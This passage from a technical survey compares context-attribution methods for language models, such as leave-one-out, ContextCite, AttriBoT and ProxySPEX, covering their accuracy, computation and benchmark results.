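Even when effects add up, ContextCite's scores can differ from LOO because the LASSO penalty pulls every weight towards zero. For the formula above, with very many ablations, the penalty lowers each positive weight by $4\lambda$, or to zero if the weight is smaller than that. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a penalty of 0.01, so the reduction would be 0.04, though software that rescales the data first would give a different figure. A uniform reduction does not reorder the large weights, but it would turn the 0.03 in the last row of the table into 0.

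The penalty's effect is less predictable with few ablations. For example, 98 sources form 4,753 pairs. In 32 random ablations, the two sources in about one of these pairs will, by chance, be both present or both absent at least 26 times. LASSO can hardly distinguish two such sources and may give most of the credit to the wrong one.

Even without a penalty, the weights would still have sampling noise. In the museum example, the best linear formula for the log-probability is off by 1 for every combination of sources, because it cannot represent the two reports' redundancy. This error acts like noise in the regression. With 32 random ablations, each weight would typically be off by about 0.35, and the leaflet would get a larger weight than a given report about one time in six. With 256 ablations, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

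Using the logit adds a systematic difference between the surrogate's weights and the LOO scores. For small probabilities, the logit is almost the same as the log-probability, so a fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 is about 4.6 on both scales. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.99 is also about 4.6 on the logit scale, but only 0.01 in log-probability. A source that makes the model slightly more certain of an answer it would have given anyway can therefore have a high weight and a LOO score close to zero. In the museum example, using logits changes the surrogate's weights from 2, 2 and 1.5 to about 2.27, 2.27 and 2.09. The order stays the same, but the leaflet's weight is now close to the other two.

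The ablations also give the model unusual contexts. With 98 sources, nearly all ablations remove between 35 and 63 sentences, so the surrogate is not fitted directly to contexts that are almost complete. Any deletion can separate a pronoun from its referent, but these ablations do so more often because half of the remaining sentences have lost the one before them.

In HotpotQA, their procedure keeps a document's title as long as any of its sentences remains. Deleting one sentence from a three-sentence document therefore never removes the title, but one in eight random ablations removes all three sentences and the title with them. As a result, the sentence weights include part of the title's effect, which is missing from the LOO scores.

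Low weights can have more than one cause. When asked which party Sir Robert Askin represented, Llama-3-8B correctly named the Liberal Party of Australia, but the highest ContextCite score was only 0.04. The model may have learned the answer in training. Repetition in the context would also produce tiny weights, and the context was an encyclopedia article about Askin that probably names or implies his party many times. Scoring the same response with the whole article removed would distinguish the two explanations and take one forward pass.

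### Approximating LOO or predicting any ablation

Liu and colleagues compare ContextCite with their own AttriBoT by how well each recovers the sources with outlying LOO scores. They treat LOO as the quantity of interest and other methods as ways to approximate it with less compute. Cohen-Wang and colleagues aim more broadly to predict how the probability changes when any set of sources is removed, and they use LOO as a baseline rather than the target.

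The case for Liu and colleagues' standard is that it concerns the context the user supplied. A Banzhaf value instead averages over billions of contexts, most of them missing about half the text. Where effects are additive, as they seem to be for sentences within a paragraph, a good surrogate should also agree with LOO, so a method that disagrees is probably making estimation errors.

Some uses of attribution, however, involve removing many sources together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the sentences with the highest ContextCite scores and had Llama-3-8B answer again, which improved its answers on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions. A source's contribution when everything else is present matters less when most of the context will be removed.

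In the museum example, the better ranking depends on how many sources we keep. If we keep only one, we would choose a report by the surrogate's ranking and the leaflet by LOO's, and the response is far more likely with the report. If we keep two, the surrogate's ranking gives us both reports but loses the museum's name, while LOO's gives us the leaflet and one report, which are enough for the response to have its full probability.

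The difference between the two standards can also make an accurate surrogate score poorly. Suppose the museum's context also contains 37 irrelevant sources. The leaflet would then be the only outlier by LOO, but a perfect surrogate would rank it third, with an average precision of 0.33. A low score against LOO can therefore come from redundancy in the context as well as from errors in the regression.

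Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggest setting aside a few ablations to test it. This is sensible, but it tests predictions for contexts with about half the sources missing, whereas LOO removes only one. In the museum example, the linear formula explains 72% of the variation in the log-probability but ranks the sources differently from LOO. Someone who needs LOO scores should also delete the top few sources one at a time.

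For a handful of retrieved documents, the choice between these scores hardly affects the amount of computation. Five documents have 32 subsets, so 32 runs are enough to compute exact LOO scores, Banzhaf values and Shapley values. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses Shapley values for small sets of retrieved documents and warns that treating the documents as independent is unrealistic because their contents tend to overlap.

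### Surrogates that include interactions

A linear surrogate has no term for a pair of sources, which is why it gives the same weights to redundant sources and to sources that the model needs together. Adding such terms makes the difference visible. Let $x_i$ be 1 if source $i$ is present and −1 if it is absent. The museum's log-probability is then exactly

$$\log p = -2.25 + x_1 + x_2 + 0.75\,x_3 - x_1 x_2$$

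If the model needed both reports, the last term would be $+x_1 x_2$, the constant would be −4.25, and the other terms would stay the same. The pair's coefficient is thus negative when the reports are redundant and positive when the model needs both.

Any function of the sources has an expansion of this kind, known as its Fourier transform, with a coefficient $c_T$ for each set of sources $T$. All three scores follow from it:

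$$\text{Banzhaf}_i = 2c_{\{i\}}, \qquad \text{Shapley}_i = 2\sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T|\text{ odd}}} \frac{c_T}{|T|}, \qquad \text{LOO}_i = 2\sum_{T \ni i} c_T$$

The first two formulas are equivalent to conversions that Butler and colleagues list, and the third follows from switching $x_i$ from 1 to −1 while the other sources are present. Interactions between two sources affect LOO but not the Banzhaf or Shapley value. For the first report, LOO is 2(1 − 1) = 0 if the reports are redundant and 2(1 + 1) = 4 if the model needs both.

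With 100 sources there are more than $10^{30}$ coefficients, so no method can estimate them all. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on most of them being close to zero. It chooses its ablations using an error-correcting code, which is normally used to recover messages sent over a noisy channel. Each important interaction leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's outputs, and a decoding algorithm uses this pattern to identify the sources involved. This avoids trying every combination and works with up to about 1,000 sources.

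On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that don't model interactions. Faithfulness here means $R^2$, the share of the variation across random ablations that the surrogate explains, not agreement with LOO. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was among the three that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. In another test, a model described an image as a dog playing with a basketball. The dog and the ball had a positive interaction, while different parts of the dog had negative interactions with each other, as expected if any one part is enough to recognise the animal.

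Computation is the main obstacle. SPEX needs roughly 20,000 runs for 100 sources, about 200 times as many as exact LOO. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. It fits gradient-boosted trees to random ablations and extracts the interactions from the trees. A decision tree predicts the output through a series of checks, such as whether the first report is present and then whether the second is. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the error left by the earlier ones.

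Trees suit this task if interactions are hierarchical, meaning that an important group of sources usually contains smaller groups that are also important. Butler and colleagues removed one member at a time from each of the strongest interactions and found that the smaller group was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. However, they tested this on film reviews and image captions, so the pattern is less certain to hold for retrieved documents. In simulations without a hierarchy, the trees did worse.

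ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than linear surrogates on average over four datasets. One was HotpotQA, where the sources were 64 to 128 sentences and the model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As the number of ablations grew, LASSO stopped improving while ProxySPEX continued to improve, which suggests that LASSO's remaining error came from interactions rather than noise. Removing the sources that ProxySPEX selected also changed the output more than removing those LASSO selected.

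These results show that interactions matter in real contexts, but they do not justify using such methods to approximate LOO. For 100 sentences, the ProxySPEX experiments used about 1,300 to 5,300 ablations, while exact LOO takes 100. Both papers also measure $R^2$ over random ablations, which gives the full context no more weight than any other combination. A LOO score calculated from the fitted expansion would add up the errors in every coefficient that involves the source.

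LOO and a linear surrogate can together reveal some of the same structure with much less computation. If the surrogate is fitted to log-probabilities, a source's LOO score minus its weight equals twice the sum of its interaction coefficients. For each museum report, this difference is 0 − 2 = −2, a sign of redundancy. If the model needed both reports, it would be 4 − 2 = +2. Sampling noise makes small differences meaningless, and the difference does not show which sources repeat each other. To find out, one could remove each pair of the ten highest-scoring sources, which takes 45 more forward passes.

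## Direct comparisons with a target model's leave-one-out scores

The most direct way to test an attribution method is to compute a target model's exact LOO scores and check how well the method recovers them. Liu and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They identified the outliers among the LOO scores in each context and used mAP to measure how highly methods that need less compute ranked these outliers. Exact LOO has an mAP of 1 in this test by definition.

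Every example pairs a question with a text that should help answer it. SQuAD 2.0 uses one Wikipedia article, HotpotQA uses passages from several, and QASPER uses a research paper on natural language processing. The last column of the table gives the time the target model took to write its response, in GPU-seconds (seconds of work by one graphics processor).

| Dataset | Examples | Type of source | Sources per example | Groups per example | Time to respond |
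|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 1,000 | Sentence | 50.1 | 10.0 paragraphs | 19.6 |
| HotpotQA | 1,000 | Sentence | 41.2 | 9.9 paragraphs | 18.0 |
| QASPER | 998 | Paragraph | 38.2 | 12.7 sections | 51.7 |

The baselines were summed attention weights, the Frobenius norm of the gradient, ContextCite and sentence similarity. For sentence similarity, a small separate model turns each source and the response into a single vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If $r$ is the response's vector and $u_i$ is the vector of source $s_i$, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

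$$\text{sim}_i = \frac{r \cdot u_i}{\lVert r \rVert\,\lVert u_i \rVert}$$

This calculation never runs the target model. A source gets the same score whether the model's answer came from that source or from training, so the method is closer to corroborative than to contributive attribution. It also handles contradictions badly. Two sentences that differ only in a date have similar vectors, so the museum's outdated page could score almost as high as the correct reports. Sentence similarity can still agree with LOO when a model copies its answer from one sentence, because the sentence that caused the answer also resembles it. It is more likely to miss a fact that the answer depended on but did not repeat.

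### Making deletions cheaper

AttriBoT still deletes sources and measures the effect, but it uses less computation to do so. It combines four techniques.

An autoregressive transformer computes a token's keys and values from that token and the ones before it. Deleting the 30th of 40 sources therefore leaves the keys and values of the first 29 unchanged, so the model can reuse them from a cache of its run on the full context and process only the last ten sources again. Over all 40 deletions, this halves the context the model has to process.

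The measured speedup was 1.6 times rather than 2. Part of the gap may come from the question and response, which follow the context and so must be reprocessed after every deletion. With 1,200 tokens of context and 300 for the question and response, the speedup would be about 1.67 times. Caching changes the scores only through rounding errors, and it recovered the outliers almost perfectly.

Proxy modelling uses a smaller model to compute leave-one-out (LOO) scores for the response that the target model wrote. The smaller model does not have to be able to write that response itself, as long as deletions from the context affect its probabilities in a similar way. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter target, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. The computation for a forward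 pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the 8-billion-parameter proxy needs about a ninth of the target's computation and the 1-billion-parameter proxy about a seventieth.

Hierarchical attribution first deletes whole paragraphs, one at a time. It then joins the few highest-scoring paragraphs into a shorter context and deletes their sentences one at a time. If a context has ten paragraphs of four sentences each and the method keeps two paragraphs, it needs ten paragraph deletions from the full context and eight sentence deletions from the shorter one. Deleting each of the 40 sentences from the full context would involve 3.75 times as much text.

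In proxy pruning, a small proxy model scores every source, and the target model then computes LOO scores for the highest-scoring sources in a context that contains only those. For very long contexts, the speedup approaches the ratio of the two models' sizes, which is 70 for the smallest Llama proxy. The speedup is much lower for ordinary contexts. With 40 sources, of which ten survive, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a speedup of 14 times with the 1-billion-parameter proxy and 5.8 times with the 8-billion-parameter one, because the target still has to be run for each of the ten deletions.

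The techniques can be combined, and in Liu and colleagues' conference presentation their speedups multiply. The paper's headline result is that AttriBoT can be more than 300 times faster than exact LOO, and 30 times faster than writing the response. Operation counts suggest which version this must be. For the context with ten paragraphs, caching, hierarchical attribution and a proxy together need about 430 times less computation than exact LOO if the proxy has 1 billion parameters, 140 times less if it has 3 billion and 53 times less if it has 8 billion. Only the smallest proxy gets past 300, so the correlation that goes with the headline speed is 0.88 rather than 0.94. (Measured times can differ from these counts, partly because the large models ran on several GPUs and the small ones on a single GPU.)

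### Where the shortcuts fail

The 8-billion-parameter proxy's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the target's, but its ten highest-scoring sources included only 85% of the target's outliers. As with the paragraph and sentence scores, a few large values can produce a high correlation even if the method misses many of the smaller outliers. Missed outliers limit the accuracy of proxy pruning. If every example had exactly one outlier, keeping ten sources would cap the mAP at about 0.86, even if the target ranked the kept sources perfectly, because a discarded outlier could rank no higher than 11th. Keeping half of the sources still gave a recall of only about 90%.

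A small proxy model also learns fewer facts in training than a larger target. If the target learned a fact, deleting the sentence that states it may hardly change the response's probability, while a proxy that never learned the fact may depend entirely on that sentence. The proxy's scores then overstate how much the target relies on the context. mAP can miss this error, because the sentence may be an outlier for both models even if its score is 5 for the proxy and 0.05 for the target.

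*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compares AttriBoT's rankings before and after three models were trained further on cybersecurity documents, which gives some idea of how much a model's knowledge can affect the ranking. Each context contained three passages from the training documents and three from documents the models had not seen. The agreement between the rankings before and after training was 0.36 for Llama 3 8B, 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and 0.47 for Qwen3-32B, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.31.

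The results suggest that two models with the same architecture can rank sources very differently if one has learned the material and the other has not. But the experiment did not test proxies, and all six passages were relevant to the question, so small changes in their scores could easily reorder them.

Liu and colleagues also tried proxies from other model families. They used Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B as proxies for the large Llama model, and Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for the large Qwen model. The techniques still worked, but less accurately than with proxies that had the same training data as the target or had learned from its outputs. The correlations of 0.88 and 0.94 may therefore overestimate the accuracy for a target that has no small related model.

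Hierarchical attribution assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and the correlation of 0.97 on HotpotQA supports this for typical paragraphs. The method can fail when sentences' effects cancel. If one sentence in a paragraph raises the log-probability by 3 and the next lowers it by 3, the paragraph scores about 0, and the method may discard both sentences.

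Redundancy between paragraphs causes a different error. Suppose the two museum reports are in separate paragraphs, and both paragraphs score 0. If the method discards both, it can no longer find where the date came from. If it keeps only one, that report becomes the only source of the date in the shortened context, and its score rises to 4. Proxy pruning can also raise a score this way, because the target computes its scores in a shortened context too. The higher score is an error relative to exact LOO, but a user who wanted to know where the date came from might prefer it.

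Liu and colleagues recommend keeping three to five paragraphs or sentences when a question depends on a small part of the context. A summary of a long article may draw on many more, in which case keeping so few would remove sources that mattered.

### What AttriBoT achieved

Liu and colleagues plot each method's mAP and GPU time but don't tabulate the values, so the results here are comparisons rather than exact figures. With the Llama target, some version of AttriBoT was the most accurate method for its GPU time on all three datasets, across several orders of magnitude of GPU time. AttriBoT could match ContextCite's mAP with orders of magnitude less GPU time. Smaller proxies were less accurate than larger ones but still beat many baselines that used far more computation.

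The paper reports that AttriBoT can be faster even than sentence similarity, which is hard to accept as a general rule. Sentence similarity processes each source once with a small model, whereas even the 1-billion-parameter proxy has to process much of the context repeatedly. Any measured speed advantage probably comes from how the researchers implemented the two methods.

The results with the Qwen target were similar except on HotpotQA, where attention weights had an mAP about 10 points higher than with the Llama target. AttriBoT was therefore no longer the best choice at every level of computation. Liu and colleagues call this performance surprising and do not explain it. The two targets are almost the same size and answered the same questions, so the difference probably comes from how each model distributes its attention. This explanation is consistent with the AT2 experiments, where the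 useful heads were in different layers in different models.

### How much text ContextCite processes

At these source counts, ContextCite saves little computation compared with exact LOO. If all sources in a context are the same length, exact LOO on $d$ sources processes $d - 1$ times as much text as the full context, or half that with caching. ContextCite keeps about half of the sources in each ablation, so 32 ablations process about as much text as 16 full contexts, regardless of the number of sources.

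The table gives the amount of text in multiples of the full context, not counting the question and the response. It includes TyDi QA to show the effect of longer contexts.

| Dataset | Sources | Exact LOO | Exact LOO with caching | ContextCite, 32 ablations | ContextCite, 256 ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER | 38 | 37 | 19 | 16 | 128 |
| HotpotQA | 41 | 40 | 20 | 16 | 128 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50 | 49 | 25 | 16 | 128 |
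| TyDi QA | 166 | 165 | 82 | 16 | 128 |

On HotpotQA, exact LOO with caching processes slightly more text than the smallest version of ContextCite, and much less than the version with 256 ablations. Caching saves ContextCite little processing because a random ablation usually removes one of the first three sources, and the model must reprocess everything after the first removed source.

AttriBoT's large computational advantage over ContextCite must therefore come mainly from its proxies. One could also fit ContextCite's surrogate to a small model's probabilities instead of the target's, which would save just as much computation per pass. Liu and colleagues do not list this combination among their baselines, so their comparison does not show that single deletions are inherently more efficient than random ones.

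ContextCite may also be much faster in practice than Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate. They estimate that 32 ablations take 32 times as much computation as generating the response, but a model writes a response one token at a time and can score a fixed response in a single pass. AttriBoT's two headline speedups imply that exact LOO takes roughly ten times as long as writing the response. If so, 32 ablations of half the context would take about four times as long as writing it.

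### ContextCite's own comparison

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out and other baselines on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They used up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail, and judged each method by its top-k drop and linear datamodeling score (LDS).

With just 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat every baseline, including LOO, and more ablations could improve it further. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. This inconsistency and the 10-point difference between the Llama and Qwen targets make it risky to use averaged attention on a new model without first comparing it with deletions.

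Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested variants of the baselines. The $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient did slightly worse than the $\ell_1$ norm, and gradient times input did worse than the gradient norm. The second result is a little surprising, because only gradient times input estimates the effect of removing a sentence. It suggests that a linear estimate at the embeddings is so inaccurate for whole sentences that being correct for small changes doesn't help.

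Further tests on Mistral-7B and two more question-answering datasets gave similar results. In a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, ContextCite with 32 ablations again beat the baselines on HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail. Llama-3-70B is close in size to Liu and colleagues' target models, so model size is unlikely to explain why the two studies' conclusions about LOO differ.

The more likely explanation is that the two papers measure different things. Liu and colleagues count every disagreement with LOO as an error, whereas most of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' measures involve removing several sources together, and LOO isn't guaranteed to do best on those.

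In the museum example with 37 irrelevant sources, a perfect surrogate can have a lower average precision than exact LOO, even though removing the surrogate's top two sources lowers the log-probability more than removing LOO's top two.

### A comparison on newer models

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* also compared AttriBoT and ContextCite on both kinds of measure, using Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models. The table gives the results for two of the paper's datasets.

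| Model and dataset | Top-1 drop: ContextCite | Top-1 drop: AttriBoT | LDS: ContextCite | LDS: AttriBoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TyDi QA | 64.2 | 38.9 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 41.7 | 23.3 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, TyDi QA | 61.7 | 99.8 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 45.2 | 92.2 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B, TyDi QA | 40.9 | 41.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B, HotpotQA | 26.5 | 27.0 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

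The paper argues that each measure favours the method that most resembles it, and the results for Qwen3-32B fit this well. AttriBoT scores slightly better on the top-1 drop, which measures the effect of a single deletion, and ContextCite scores slightly better on the LDS, which uses random ablations.

The top-1 drops for the two smaller models are harder to believe. On Llama 3 8B, removing ContextCite's top source lowers the log-probability much more than removing AttriBoT's. That would be impossible if AttriBoT had computed exact LOO scores for the same responses and sources. A proxy or heavy pruning could explain it, but then the reversal on Qwen3-8B is odd. For that model on HotpotQA, removing AttriBoT's top source has as large an effect as removing ContextCite's top five. The responses or settings may have differed between methods, so these drops are weak evidence about which method is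 better.

If the LDS values are reliable, they suggest the choice between LOO and a surrogate often matters less than in the museum example. On both Qwen3 models, AttriBoT's scores predicted the effects of random ablations almost as well as ContextCite's, even though ContextCite is fitted to such ablations. This would be unlikely if most contexts were highly redundant.

The comparison also included TracLLM, which combines LOO-style scores with a search through long contexts, and TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations instead of the response's probability. Over the three main datasets, TracLLM had LDS values between 0.64 and 0.82, and TokenShapley had values between 0.11 and 0.56.

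The ranking changed when the researchers measured correct answers instead of probabilities. Using multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, they tested how much of the accuracy gained from the context remained with only the top passages, and how much disappeared when those passages were removed. For Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three passages preserved the whole gain, while AttriBoT's preserved 78%. Removing TracLLM's top three eliminated 44% of the gain, and removing AttriBoT's eliminated 24%. TracLLM's top three could preserve the whole gain while the other three still provided more than half of it because all six passages were chosen to help with the same question, and single deletions are least informative in such contexts.

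After the further training, the scores from AttriBoT, ContextCite and TracLLM shifted towards lower values. The paper treats this as a failure because the passages still support the answers. But the shift is correct if the scores are meant to measure LOO, because deleting a passage that states a fact should have less effect once the model has learned that fact.

### Long prompts with one relevant message

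The contexts in AttriBoT's experiments average at most about 4,100 tokens. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents a benchmark for longer prompts. Each prompt contains a message giving an invented password, surrounds it with unrelated text, and ends by asking for the password. The benchmark measures a method's hit ratio, the share of its total score that it gives to the system prompt, the message and the question. Everything else should score close to zero.

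The table gives hit ratios in percent for Mistral-7B. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and AtMan changes the attention to a token and measures the effect. ABO is the paper's own method.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 13.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
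| TokenSHAP | 15.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| AtMan | 20.2 | 13.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 45.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods break down on long prompts. The gradient scores are poor at every length, but much of the decline for the other methods comes from how the hit ratio is calculated. The relevant text stays at about 72 tokens while the irrelevant text grows, so even tiny scores for irrelevant tokens add up to a large share of the total. With AT2, the average relevant token scores about 3.3 times as much as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens, and about 8 times as much at 10,000. By this measure, AT2 separates the two groups better in the longer prompt, although its hit ratio falls from 20.4% to 5.6%.

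The benchmark also has no LOO scores. Its scoring treats the unrelated text as having no effect, which is reasonable for a password that appears only once, but deleting an ordinary word can still change the probability slightly. Exact LOO might therefore score below 100% too. The hit ratio also counts every word of the system prompt and the question as relevant, even words whose deletion would change nothing.

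ABO, short for Attention Bias Optimization, adds an adjustable number $\alpha_i$ to the raw attention scores for each input token $i$, in every head and layer. It then searches for the values that minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

Here $y$ is the token to explain, $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty pushes every $\alpha_i$ down, but $\alpha_i$ stays higher if reducing the attention to its token would make the answer less likely. ABO adjusts all tokens together, which is closer to finding a set of tokens that is enough to produce the answer than to deleting one at a time. However, lowering every $\alpha_i$ by the same amount reduces the penalty without changing the attention weights, so the scores can depend on where the search starts and stops. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge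 that results vary between runs.

A second test is less sensitive to small scores for irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured the model's accuracy. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 79.6% using the gradient norm, 81.2% using AT2 and 81.7% using ABO. With 95% removed, the accuracies were 10.1%, 36.2% and 51.2%, respectively. Even a crude score can identify text that is safe to remove, but finding the few tokens the model needs is much harder.

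### Agents and closed models

Most of these comparisons use short answers to questions, for which a few sources usually matter. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) instead tested sentence scores on the actions of AI agents. It used Hit@k, which checks whether at least one of the $k$ selected sentences is correct. LOO and ContextCite tied at 0.8125 and 0.9375 for the two smallest values of $k$. These scores equal 13/16 and 15/16, so the test may have included very few cases, and the tie is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on a larger set.

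All the target models that these studies name have published weights, so researchers can compute the probability of any response after any deletion. Companies that sell access to closed models often don't provide these probabilities. A proxy can still score the sources for a closed model's response, because it needs only the text of the prompt and the response. But without the target's probabilities, nobody outside the company can check whether the proxy's scores match the target's LOO scores.
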